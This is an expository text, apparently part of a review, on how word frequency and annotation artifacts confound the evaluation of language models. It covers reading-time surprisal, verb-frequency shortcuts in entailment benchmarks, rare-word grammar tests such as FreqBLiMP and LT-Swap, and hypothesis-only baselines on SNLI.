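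Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction*, asked how much context contributes once frequency has been taken out of surprisal. They used eye-tracking data from 11 languages, in which surprisal and rarity had a correlation of .57. With both variables scaled to a standard deviation of 1, their corrected measure is:

corrected surprisal = surprisal − .57 × rarity

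A word that is 2 standard deviations rarer than average should have a surprisal 1.14 above average. If its actual surprisal is 1.5 above average, the corrected value is .36.

The corrected measure explained much less of the variance in reading times than ordinary surprisal did, and Opedal and colleagues concluded that earlier studies may have overstated the role of context. But the correction attributes all the variance that frequency and surprisal share to frequency, so it necessarily reduces the share attributed to context, while the fit of the whole regression stays the same. Opedal and colleagues therefore also tried attributing all the shared variance to surprisal, and frequency still explained more than surprisal in most of the languages.

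One weakness of this comparison is that surprisal came from a language model while the frequencies came from other text. Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, repeated the comparison with both taken from the same model. They had the model generate text and added up the probability it gave each word at every position, rather than only counting the words it produced. This gave more stable estimates and was especially useful for words that never appeared in the generated text.

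The source of the word frequencies can greatly change how much context appears to reduce a word's surprisal. After "The soup was seasoned with", both *salt* and *coriander* are more likely than their overall frequencies would suggest. With the outside frequencies, context reduced their surprisal by nearly the same amount, 11.7 for *salt* and 11.5 for *coriander*, but with the model's own frequencies, the reductions were 16.7 and 22.9. Even so, frequency remained a stronger predictor of reading times than surprisal. The model's estimates also have a weakness, because its generated text contained a disproportionate amount of Hebrew, Greek and Russian.

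Context still matters in reading. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish readers, found that surprisal explained differences in reading times that frequency and word length did not. The standardized effect was .073 when the language model was given the previous 20 words and .050 when given only three. Conversely, Goodkind and Bicknell (2021), in *Local word statistics affect reading times independently of surprisal*, found that the probabilities of two- and three-word sequences affect reading times even after controlling for surprisal, as earlier work had found for single-word frequency.

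## Verb frequency in tests of textual entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In a test of textual entailment, also called natural language inference, a system reads a *premise* and a *hypothesis* and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. "Kennedy was killed in Dallas" entails "Kennedy died in Dallas", so the correct answer is yes. Some tests allow only yes or no, while in others the system must also decide whether the premise contradicts the hypothesis or leaves it open.

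Many entailments hold in only one direction. If Ann whispered to Ben, she talked to him, but she could have talked to him without whispering. As with nouns such as *fish* and *cod*, the more general verb is usually the more common one. A system can therefore use a shortcut and answer yes whenever the hypothesis has the more frequent verb. This rule gives the right answer for *whisper to* and *talk to* in both directions. But it would also wrongly give yes for "Ann whispered to Ben, so Ann worked for Ben", because *work* is more common than *whisper*.

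### How many answers the rule gets right

Most of the evidence comes from a dataset called Levy/Holt. Each item has two statements that mention the same two people, places or things but use different verbs or verb phrases. The dataset contains every pair in both directions. According to *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* (2022), its test portion has 892 pairs in which only one statement entails the other. These pairs make up the "directional subset", which has 1,784 items. The correct answer is yes for exactly half of them.

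McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, used Google Books counts for 1950 to 2019 to compare the frequencies of the two verb phrases in each item. They set aside a third of the items, those in which the two frequencies were similar. For the rest, the frequency rule gave the correct answer for 972, which they called *consistent*, and the wrong answer for 220, which they called *adversarial*.

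The rule is therefore right for 82% of the items with a clear difference in frequency. With guesses on the others, it would get about 71% of the whole directional subset right. On RTE-1, an older test with longer and more varied sentences, the split was 286 to 247, or 54%, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

### Yes answers to unrelated premises

The rule's success on Levy/Holt does not show that language models use it. A model that answered from the verbs' meanings would also tend to answer yes when the hypothesis has the more common verb. McKenna and colleagues separated the two explanations by replacing the verb in each premise with a random one that fits the same kinds of nouns. In one original item, the premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". The new premise is "George Bush resided in Texas". After the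 replacement, the correct answer should always be no, so every yes counts as an error.

McKenna and colleagues tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, with four solved examples in each prompt. The models were about twice as likely to give a false yes when they classified the hypothesis as a known fact. To keep memorized facts from affecting the frequency test, the researchers replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" and "food Y". The rate of false yes answers was then higher when the hypothesis had the more frequent verb than when the premise did, by a factor of 1.6 for LLaMA, 1.8 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM. The effect was smaller with the original names.

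LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so the bias does not depend on later fine-tuning. However, the ratios are probably somewhat too high. McKenna and colleagues checked the random pairs by hand and found that 9.6% were real entailments by accident. Such accidents should be more common when the hypothesis has a general verb, because more statements entail such a hypothesis.

Suppose accidental entailments make up 15% of the items with a more frequent hypothesis verb and 5% of the items with a more frequent premise verb. A model with no frequency bias might answer yes to 80% of real entailments and 15% of everything else. It would then answer yes to about 25% of the first group and 18% of the second, a ratio of 1.4. With these invented figures, accidental entailments would explain only part of the effect.

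McKenna and colleagues also scored the models on the consistent and adversarial items with their original premises. They used the area under the precision-recall curve, or *AUC*, which differs from the AUC in the metaphor studies. *Precision* is the share of a system's yes answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real entailments it answers yes to. Lowering the confidence needed for a yes raises recall and usually lowers precision. The AUC averages precision over all levels of recall. The table below rescales the scores so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 100.

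| Model | Original names, consistent | Original names, adversarial | Placeholders, consistent | Placeholders, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 42.1 | 32.3 | 55.3 | 34.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.5 | 43.2 | 50.4 | 35.0 |
| PaLM-540B | 63.3 | 53.0 | 59.9 | 47.3 |

All three models did worse on the adversarial items, by about 10 points with names and 16 with placeholders. But they stayed well above chance, which a system using only frequency could not do. In a smaller check, GPT-4's F1 score was 74.6 on the consistent items and 69.7 on the adversarial ones. Always answering yes would score 66.7 on either set.

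### Verb frequencies in four datasets

Two years later, Liang Cheng, Zhaowei Wang and Mark Steedman asked whether models also learn the shortcut from their training datasets. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, they calculated the average frequency of the verbs in premises and hypotheses, separately for each correct answer. They multiplied all the frequencies by a constant, so only their ratios are meaningful.

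| Dataset | Yes: premise | Yes: hypothesis | No: premise | No: hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment graphs | 36.05 | 209.10 | 109.35 | 32.84 |
| Levy/Holt | 9.97 | 24.29 | 8.38 | 6.53 |
| RTE | 60.89 | 62.24 | 73.01 | 60.09 |
| MNLI | 69.30 | 72.71 | 69.10 | 65.80 |

In all four datasets, the hypothesis has more frequent verbs than the premise when the answer is yes and less frequent verbs when the answer is no. Cheng, Wang and Steedman describe this as a consistent frequency bias, but its size varies across the datasets. When the answer is yes, the average verb frequency in the hypothesis is 5.8 times that in the premise in the entailment graphs and 2.4 times in Levy/Holt. It is only 5% higher in MNLI, a large collection with hypotheses written by people, and 2% higher in RTE.

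Averages of raw frequencies are also a poor guide to how often the rule works, because a few very common verbs can dominate them. Suppose the answer to ten items is yes, and each premise verb has a frequency of 20. In nine of the items the hypothesis verb has a frequency of 15, and in the tenth it is *have*, with a frequency of 500. The hypothesis average is 63.5, about three times the premise average, but the frequency rule is right on only one item. Averaging logarithms would reduce this problem, and McKenna and colleagues avoided it by counting the items on which the rule is right.

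In the directional subset of Levy/Holt, every pair appears in both orders, once with each answer, so the premise average for yes should equal the hypothesis average for no. The table gives 9.97 and 6.53, so its Levy/Holt row probably covers more of the dataset than the directional subset that Cheng, Wang and Steedman used to test models.

### What fine-tuning improved

The entailment graphs have by far the largest frequency gap and also had the largest effect as training data. An *entailment graph* is a network of verb phrases with links from each phrase to those it entails. In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) built 11,000 training examples from such graphs to stop models from relying on remembered facts. They inserted random names into the statements, producing examples like "Steve Jobs was assassinated in London" and "Steve Jobs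 died in London". Training on these examples raised LLaMA-3-8B's AUC on the directional subset from 66.9 to 73.7.

Cheng, Wang and Steedman divided Levy/Holt into consistent and adversarial items to see where such gains came from. Their AUC scores are not rescaled, so random guessing would score about 50 if each subset has equal numbers of yes and no answers.

| Model | Consistent, before | Consistent, after | Adversarial, before | Adversarial, after |
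|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 74.0 | 85.2 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 73.5 | 80.8 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.3 | 83.6 | 57.2 | 58.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 84.3 | 85.3 | 70.6 | 69.7 |

LLaMA-3-8B gained 11.2 points on the consistent items and less than one point on the adversarial ones. Mistral gained 18.3 and 1.6 points, while DeepSeek gained 7.3 on the consistent items and lost 2.8 on the adversarial ones. Anyone who looked only at the overall score would have concluded that these models had improved at inference in general.

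Fine-tuning hardly changed the 70B model, leaving it only slightly ahead of the fine-tuned 8B model on the consistent items but still about 7 points ahead on the adversarial items. Its larger size did not remove the gap between the two types of item, since even before fine-tuning it scored 13.7 points lower on the adversarial items than on the consistent ones.

The way the training examples were made may explain why they favour frequent hypothesis verbs. Cheng, Li and colleagues scored possible entailments with Weeds similarity, which compares the names that occur with each verb phrase. It is related to WeedsPrec, the measure that tends to treat the more frequent of two nouns as the more general. If the same happened with verbs, frequency helped to decide which examples got the answer yes, and the models learned from those answers. Random names would prevent a model from using remembered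 facts but would not remove this effect of frequency.

Training on RTE and MNLI had a different effect. With RTE, LLaMA-3-8B's score stayed at 74.0 on the consistent items and fell to 57.5 on the adversarial ones. With MNLI, both scores fell, to 72.3 and 58.9. Cheng, Wang and Steedman take the wider gaps between the scores as further evidence that training increases reliance on frequency, but greater reliance should also have raised the score on the consistent items. The frequency gaps in these datasets are small, so the models may not have had much of a pattern to learn.

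### How much of the gain is due to frequency

The smaller models seem to have learned more than the shortcut from fine-tuning on the entailment graphs, because their adversarial scores did not fall. A system that ranked the items only by the difference in frequency would score 100 on the consistent items and about 31 on the adversarial ones, so relying more on frequency should raise the consistent score and lower the adversarial one.

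A simple model shows what else may have happened. Suppose a system uses the frequency rule on a share *s* of the items and judges the others by meaning, with an accuracy of *r*. Its accuracy on the two subsets is then:

- consistent: *s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*
- adversarial: (1 − *s*) × *r*

The difference between the two accuracies is *s*, and dividing the adversarial accuracy by 1 − *s* gives *r*. If LLaMA-3-8B's scores were accuracies, fine-tuning would have raised *s* from .12 to .23 and *r* from .70 to .81. The model would have become better at judging meaning but would have judged it on fewer items, so its accuracy on the adversarial items would have stayed about the same.

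These numbers are only an illustration, because AUC is not accuracy and real models do not switch between two methods in this way. They do show that some real learning can occur while the adversarial score stays flat. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives almost no change in either quantity.

Small differences between the adversarial scores could easily be due to chance. Cheng, Wang and Steedman did not report how many items each subset had, but if their subsets were similar in size to those of McKenna and colleagues, the adversarial subset had about 220 items. An accuracy of 60% on that many items would have a margin of error of more than 6 points, and the true margin would be larger because the items come from only 110 different pairs. The gains of 11 and 18 points on the consistent items are much harder to explain by chance.

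### Whether the adversarial items are harder anyway

The subsets probably differ in more than whether frequency points to the right answer, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of frequency. Many directional pairs in Levy/Holt come from adding or removing a word or two, as in "India exports tons of rice" and "India exports rice", or "ephedrine is widely used in medicine" and "ephedrine is used in medicine". A longer phrase can't occur more often than a shorter phrase it contains, so these pairs are almost always consistent. They are also easy, because a system can get them right by checking whether deleting words from the premise produces the hypothesis, much as the length rule worked for *lapdog* and *dog*.

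In an adversarial pair, the verb in the entailing statement is the more common one. Common verbs have more senses, so the system may have to work out which sense applies before it can judge what follows. *Adam's Law* (2026) reports that language models do better on tasks such as mathematics and translation when the wording is more common. Models could therefore also do worse on a subset with rarer phrases overall, even if they don't use the frequency rule.

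Of the two main experiments, McKenna and colleagues' gives the better evidence that models use frequency. Its random premises remove most of the real entailments, so differences in how hard those entailments are to recognise cannot explain the false yes answers. The fine-tuning experiment compares each model with itself on the same items, so a fixed difference in difficulty cannot explain the uneven gains unless harder items also improve more slowly. A more direct test would replace one verb in a pair with a synonym of a different frequency and change nothing else.

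The directional subset has weaknesses besides frequency, since a model that sees only the hypothesis can beat chance on it. In *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2022) therefore also used ANT, a newer dataset in which experts judged entailments between groups of phrases with the same meaning. ANT's directional subset has 2,930 items.

### Evidence of an entailment, or a shortcut

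Verb frequency gives some indication of which way an entailment runs. Cheng, Wang and Steedman looked up verb pairs in WordNet and found an average frequency of 12.18 for the more general verbs and 4.13 for the more specific ones. They argue that models that learn this frequency pattern partly learn the direction from specific to general, and that this explains why the pattern improves the models' scores.

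Frequency is reasonable evidence of which phrase entails the other when someone knows only that one of them does. In the Levy/Holt items with a clear difference in frequency, the odds are more than four to one that the rarer phrase entails the more common one. A reader who has never seen the word *perambulate* could sensibly guess that perambulating is a kind of walking and not the reverse.

In practice, a system must also determine whether either phrase entails the other. The full Levy/Holt test set has 12,921 items, of which 9,198 are unrelated pairs and 1,939 are paraphrases that entail each other. Frequency doesn't help with either kind, because the answer is the same in both directions. On the full test, the frequency rule would get about 53% right, while always answering no would get 78%. The false yes answers to random premises are what one would expect from a system that uses evidence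 about direction before establishing that the phrases are related.

Frequency may be part of what people mean by word simplicity and metaphor novelty, but it is not part of entailment between verbs. Whispering entails talking regardless of how often people use either word. If English speakers started to use *whisper* more than *talk*, the frequency rule would give the wrong answer. Frequency can be evidence of an entailment, but a score that depends on it overstates how well a system understands the verbs.

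### When the direction reverses

The link between frequency and generality weakens among very general words. Research on nouns has found that people use everyday categories like *dog* more than narrower ones or broader ones like *mammal*, and McKenna and colleagues (2022) assume that verbs work similarly. *Eat* is more specific than *ingest* but much more common, so the frequency rule wrongly predicts that "She ingested the mushroom" entails "She ate the mushroom" and that the reverse does not hold.

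Other entailments have little to do with generality. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), in *Talking the Talk Does Not Entail Walking the Walk*, separate verbs that name a way of doing something, like *whisper*, from cases like *succeed*, which entails *try*, and *forget*, which entails *know*. Trying is not a more general kind of succeeding. WordNet lists 114,490 verb pairs of the first kind and 2,352 of the second, so an average over its general and specific verbs is almost no evidence about the second kind.

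Negation reverses the direction of entailment. If Ann did not talk to Ben, she did not whisper to him, so the statement with the more common verb now entails the one with the rarer verb. The frequency rule is therefore wrong about the negated version of every pair it gets right without negation. Words like *all* can have a similar effect. *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) gives the example "All cats are beautiful", which entails "my new white cat is beautiful".

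McKenna and colleagues found this problem in 2023 while choosing prompts. GPT-3.5 performed at chance with three templates that reversed each entailment and negated both sides, for instance by asking whether the hypothesis being false means that the premise is false too. A fixed preference for one direction might explain this result, but a general difficulty with negation could explain it equally well.

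Newer models can handle simple negation well. In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) gave models a claim and three statements, only one of which was about the same event as the claim. Qwen3-8B was right 98.9% of the time and Phi-4 Mini 89.4%. But four of the seven models tested scored below 60% when no statement matched the claim and the correct answer was that it was impossible to tell. In the matching items, the statement and the claim always had the same verb, so the frequency rule could not apply. Adding pairs like *whisper* and *talk* to such a test would show whether models that understand negation are still biased towards the more common verb.

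Recognising direction remains difficult in at least one other kind of test. *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) asked language models to identify the relation between two dictionary definitions in both orders. For hypernyms, the models were right in both orders only 22% of the time without examples and 18% with five examples. The most common result was a partly correct answer (39% and 44%), often with the relation right in one order and wrong in the other. A preference for one direction would produce this pattern, but that preference need not come from word frequency.

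The models in the direct tests of the frequency shortcut include GPT-3.5, LLaMA 3 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how much the newer models depend on verb frequency.

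## Grammar tests rewritten with rare words

The best-known grammar tests for language models use mostly common words. A model could do well because it has often seen those words together, and fail when the same rule applies to unfamiliar words. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) rewrote one of these tests with rarer and rarer words. The sentences became far less probable, but overall accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Some kinds of sentence, however, became much harder.

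### How minimal pairs protect against frequency

A *minimal pair* is two nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) used templates to generate 1,000 pairs for each of 67 sentence types. GPT-2 chose correctly on 81.5% of pairs and individual people on 88.6%.

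The log probability of a sentence is the sum of the log probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. Here are some invented values for two pairs:

| Word | Cats, *annoy* | Cats, *annoys* | Axolotls, *annoy* | Axolotls, *annoys* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| cats / axolotls | −6 | −6 | −14 | −14 |
| annoy / annoys | −7 | −10 | −8 | −11 |
| Tim | −6 | −6.5 | −6 | −6.5 |
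| Total | −21 | −24.5 | −30 | −33.5 |

Replacing *cats* with *axolotls* lowers both totals by 9 but leaves the gap at 3.5, so the model still passes. Words before the verb add the same amount to both sentences in a pair, but *Tim* adds slightly different amounts because it follows different verb forms.

The comparison works only within a pair. In the table, the ungrammatical sentence about cats has a higher total than the grammatical one about axolotls. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in real tests. GPT-2 and Llama 3 scored the grammatical sentence higher in about 80% of minimal pairs. But when the researchers pooled all the sentences, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Subtracting each word's log frequency and dividing by the sentence's length did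 not raise that figure above 75%.

Minimal pairs control for word frequency less well when the two sentences contain different content words. One type of pair contrasts "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" with "Andrea isn't responded by Irene", so the gap in log probability also depends on how common *avoided* and *responded* are. If the wrong verb is ten times as common, its sentence gains roughly ln 10, or 2.3, which could cancel a real preference for the grammatical sentence. In a more extreme example from Hu and colleagues, a model that has learned the rule might still give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because the name Cordelia is so rare in text.

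### The same test at three levels of frequency

White and Arase regenerated all 67 sentence types at three levels of frequency, with 67,000 pairs at each level. They controlled the frequency of the nouns, verbs and adjectives, which make up between three and four of the roughly eight words in a sentence, and left names and words like *the* alone. The common words have Zipf values from 3.5 to 5.5, the rare words from 2.4 to 3.2 and the rarest from 1.2 to 2.2. BLiMP's vocabulary was too small for this, so they added words from WordNet and other databases, along with information such as which verbs take an object.

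They tested seven models that had been trained only to predict text:

| Model | Common | Rare | Rarest | Change, common to rarest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
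| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

White and Arase also sorted the grammatical sentences into finer frequency bins. From the highest bin to the lowest, log probability per word fell by 2.58 on average. With natural logarithms, that drop makes each word about 13 times less probable and lowers the total log probability of an eight-word sentence by about 20. The average gap between the two sentences in a pair is much smaller, but it hardly changed, from 2.70 with common words to 2.62 with the rarest.

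Regenerating the sentences lowered accuracy about as much as making the words rare. Six of the seven models did worse on the new common-word pairs than on the original BLiMP, and the median drop was 1.6 points, although the words were about equally common. Word frequency had only a small effect on the overall score, even though there had been good reason to suspect that common words were inflating BLiMP scores.

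Familiar word combinations do not explain the high scores either. White and Arase looked up combinations such as a verb and its object in a large corpus of American English. The share of combinations missing from the corpus rose from 17.7% with common words to 86.3% with the rarest, yet average accuracy fell by only 1.5 points.

Rare words also consist of more tokens, which could have hidden part of the effect. When White and Arase compared only pairs with nearly the same number of tokens, the average decline grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points. But this comparison used only about a third of the pairs.

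### Which sentences became harder

The average change is small, but it combines large changes in both directions. To study them, White and Arase also used a second scoring method. They asked each model whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and checked which sentence in the pair got the higher probability of "Yes". The table gives average accuracy with common words and with the rarest words. The yes-or-no figures exclude Gemma 4 E4B, which performed near chance on such questions.

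| What the pair tests | Example with rare words (wrong version in brackets) | Sentence probability | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | These enterprisers were lugged (lolled) by the gasman | 80.4% → 65.8% | 91.4% → 76.2% |
| Leaving out the object | Shysters thieve (chasten) | 67.3% → 64.6% | 87.0% → 72.6% |
| Gender | Every opa isn't slicing himself (itself) | 97.4% → 90.1% | 97.9% → 89.4% |
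| Agreement across a clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes (chafe) | 66.3% → 74.7% | 82.3% → 87.3% |

The biggest losses came where the answer depends on a fact about a particular word. Nothing in the form of *loll* shows that it takes no object, so a model has to learn that from seeing the verb used. It must also know that an *opa* is a grandfather to prefer *himself* to *itself*. But for agreement, the ending of *chafes* shows that the verb is singular, even if the verb is rare.

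Unequal frequencies within the pairs probably did not cause the losses on passives. Paired words such as *lugged* and *lolled* come from the same Zipf range. That range is one point wide for the rarest words and two points wide for the common ones, so mismatches should lower scores more among the common words.

Rare words can even make agreement easier. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the verb must agree with *lieutenant*, but *sergeants have* is a familiar sequence, which can lead a model to prefer *have*. Replacing *sergeants* with the rare word *zombis* removes that familiar sequence.

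The two scoring methods give different results for pairs about leaving out the object. Accuracy based on sentence probability hardly changed with rare words, but it was already only 67% with common words, so it had less room to fall.

### Where the rare words ran out

For some constructions, White and Arase could not find enough suitable rare words and used the closest available ones. Two sentence types, both contrasting adjectives like *tedious* with words like *supposed*, show how this can affect a score. "All girls are tedious to treasure" is grammatical, but replacing *tedious* with *supposed* makes it ungrammatical because *treasure* then lacks an object. In the other type, the object is present, so only *supposed* is grammatical.

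In the middle frequency set, all the words like *tedious* were in the intended range, but only about 11% of those like *supposed* were. The others were presumably more common, since English has few rare words of that kind. From the common set to the middle set, accuracy fell from 46.8% to 27.3% on items where a word like *tedious* was correct, and rose from 77.5% to 90.4% on items where a word like *supposed* was correct. This pattern would be expected if the more common word makes its sentence more probable. With yes-or-no questions, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points in the first case and rose by only 3.7 in the second.

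White and Arase treat these results with caution, and the opposite changes largely cancel out in the overall average. But a researcher who looked only at the first sentence type could easily conclude that models can no longer handle this construction when its words are rare.

### Odd sentences and other ways to score them

Sentences made from very rare words are often strange, and people find some of them hard too. Three native English speakers judged 720 sentence pairs of 12 types. On the types where models' accuracy had declined, the speakers chose the intended sentence in 97.7% of their decisions with common words and 87.7% with the rarest. They could not decide on 15.6% of pairs with common words and 32.5% with the rarest. In more than half of the undecided cases with the rarest words, they said they did not know some of the words.

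When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, the models' decline on these types shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Faulty or ambiguous sentences may account for part of the loss. The decline may also have shrunk partly because the filter discarded the most obscure words, whose effect the test is meant to measure. Unnaturalness alone cannot explain the losses, because people rated the sentences in the stable types as equally or more unnatural and still chose correctly about 98% of the time.

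The scoring method can affect accuracy more than word frequency does. Placing each sentence after a line describing it as grammatically acceptable raised the seven models' average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.7% and reduced the decline with rare words from 1.5 to 0.8 points. With yes-or-no questions, the decline was 1.6 to 4.5 points for the six models that could answer them.

The difference was greatest for a version of Gemma 4 31B further trained to follow instructions. It scored 58.9% by sentence probability and 88.3% on yes-or-no questions. The low score probably reflects how that training changed the probabilities of isolated sentences rather than a poor knowledge of grammar.

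### Nouns that both sentences share

An earlier study, *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (Yu, Sie and colleagues, 2020), also looked for a frequency effect and found almost none. It tested hundreds of nouns with GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL, using 500 sets of sentences for each noun in each of ten sentence types. The sentences tested verb agreement or the use of *himself* and *themselves*. Some nouns did consistently better than others, even across models. But frequency explained at most 0.1% of the variation (a correlation of about .03), even though the most common nouns occurred more than 10,000 times as often as the rarest.

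Verbs gave a very different result. In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) had BERT choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb. BERT made errors in 2.2% of artificial sentences when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one in the training text, and in 62.5% when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. *Combat*, for example, is also a noun and occurs 102 times as often as *combats*, so BERT is likely to make an error when *combats* is correct.

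To check that frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues trained new copies of BERT on text in which they controlled how often 60 verbs appeared. When they made the wrong form of a verb more common and kept the frequency of the correct form constant, BERT made more errors. A simple classifier could still tell from BERT's internal activations whether the verb was singular or plural, about as well as before, so BERT apparently had the information it needed even when it predicted the more common form.

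The two studies are compatible because word frequency affects a minimal pair mainly through the words that differ. "The horse walks" and "The horse walk" both contain *horse*, so its frequency largely cancels out, but the frequencies of *walks* and *walk* do not. Yu and colleagues studied only nouns, so their result does not show that frequency is harmless in grammar tests generally.

### Words that a model has seen only once

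The rarest words in FreqBLiMP may not be rare for a large model. White and Arase could not count words in the models' training data, so they took their frequencies from general word lists. A word with a Zipf value of 1.2 occurs about 16 times per billion words, or about 160,000 times in 10 trillion words of similar text. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to Hu and colleagues, so even such a word probably appeared often enough for the model to learn a good deal about it.

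Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty in *LongTail-Swap* by testing small models trained on known texts of 10 million or 100 million words, so they could choose words that a model had seen exactly once or more than 500 times. Their benchmark, LT-Swap, uses sets of four sentences. In one set, the correct sentences are "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea", and the incorrect ones swap *cat* and *boat*. The score compares the average log probability of the two correct sentences with that of the two incorrect ones. Each pair contains both words once, so a general preference for common words cannot decide the result.

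With this design, the models trained on 100 million words were more accurate on more frequent words in a task that swaps forms like *sleep* and *sleeping*, with an average correlation of .92. When Algayres and colleagues scored ordinary pairs instead, the correlation was −.34. An imbalance between the swapped words can therefore hide a frequency effect as well as create one.

Frequency mattered much more in LT-Swap than in FreqBLiMP. The table shows how far average accuracy fell from the most common words to the rarest, in percentage points:

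| Task | 10 million words of training | 100 million words of training |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning (*cat* or *boat*) | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word form (*sleep* or *sleeping*) | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement (*strategist* or *strategists*) | 12.6 | 7.9 |

The rarest words in the meaning task had occurred once in training. In the other two tasks, the rarest words included forms that had never occurred, such as a regular plural whose singular was in the training text.

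Accuracy on agreement fell least, as in FreqBLiMP, and the way models divide words into tokens may help explain why. Algayres and colleagues trained otherwise similar models on single characters, parts of words and whole words. The character model did best on word forms and agreement, where its accuracy fell only slightly for rare words. It can recognise an *-s* or *-ed* on a word it has never seen, but it can't work out the word's meaning from the ending, and its accuracy on the meaning task fell sharply.

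## Items answered with part of the input removed

A *partial-input baseline* can reveal a confound that nobody has thought of, whereas most of the tests so far checked for a particular suspected property, such as word frequency or length. Researchers remove enough of every item that it cannot be solved as intended, then measure how well a system does with the rest. A score above chance means that the remaining part contains information about the answers. Levy and colleagues did this with hypernyms, giving classifiers only the second word of each pair.

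### Hypotheses without premises

The best-known results come from SNLI, an entailment dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. Its builders showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked them to write three hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral) and one definitely false (contradiction). Without the caption, a reader should be unable to tell which is which.

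Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its only input was the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each hypothesis. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MNLI, which has more varied premises, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, where always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

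In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network on ten datasets without giving it the premises. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table shows five of the ten datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best system at the time |
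|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | Crowdworkers | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Templates | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| FN+ | Premises with one word replaced | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| SICK | Rules that rewrite sentences | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |

On SPR, the network did better than the best published system. SPR hypotheses describe participants in an event, for instance as sentient. "Experts were sentient" is true and "The campaign was sentient" is false almost regardless of the premise, so some of this score reflects knowledge of the world. In FN+, the clue was grammar, because unsuitable replacement words had produced hypotheses such as "That is the way the system creations". Among hypotheses the network had classified correctly, Poliak and colleagues checked 50 that were entailed and 50 that were not. They found that 88% of the entailed ones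 were grammatical, compared with 20% of the others.

### How the cue words got there

To find the words that gave labels away, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each word occurred with each label:

share of label *l* for word *w* = (occurrences of *w* in hypotheses with label *l*) / (all occurrences of *w*)

The word *sleeping* occurred 108 times in the SNLI hypotheses counted, and 88% of those occurrences were in hypotheses labeled contradiction. All 52 occurrences of *Nobody* were also in hypotheses with that label. For *tall*, 93% of occurrences were in hypotheses labeled neutral, and for *instrument*, 90% were in hypotheses labeled entailment.

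These patterns come from the ways crowdworkers saved effort. The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker can contradict almost any of them by writing that the person is asleep. Many photos show dogs, which probably explains why *cat* is also a sign of contradiction. For a neutral hypothesis, a worker can add a detail that the caption leaves open, such as someone's height or the reason for an action. For an entailed one, a worker can simply replace a specific word with a general one, such as *guitar* with *instrument*. General words tend to be common, so this habit may also contribute to the small difference in verb frequency that Cheng, Wang and Steedman found in MNLI.

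The instructions probably encouraged some of these habits. They used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that *animal* and *outdoors* were among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the dataset. The neutral example added a purpose, "to catch a stick", and purpose clauses became a sign of neutral hypotheses.

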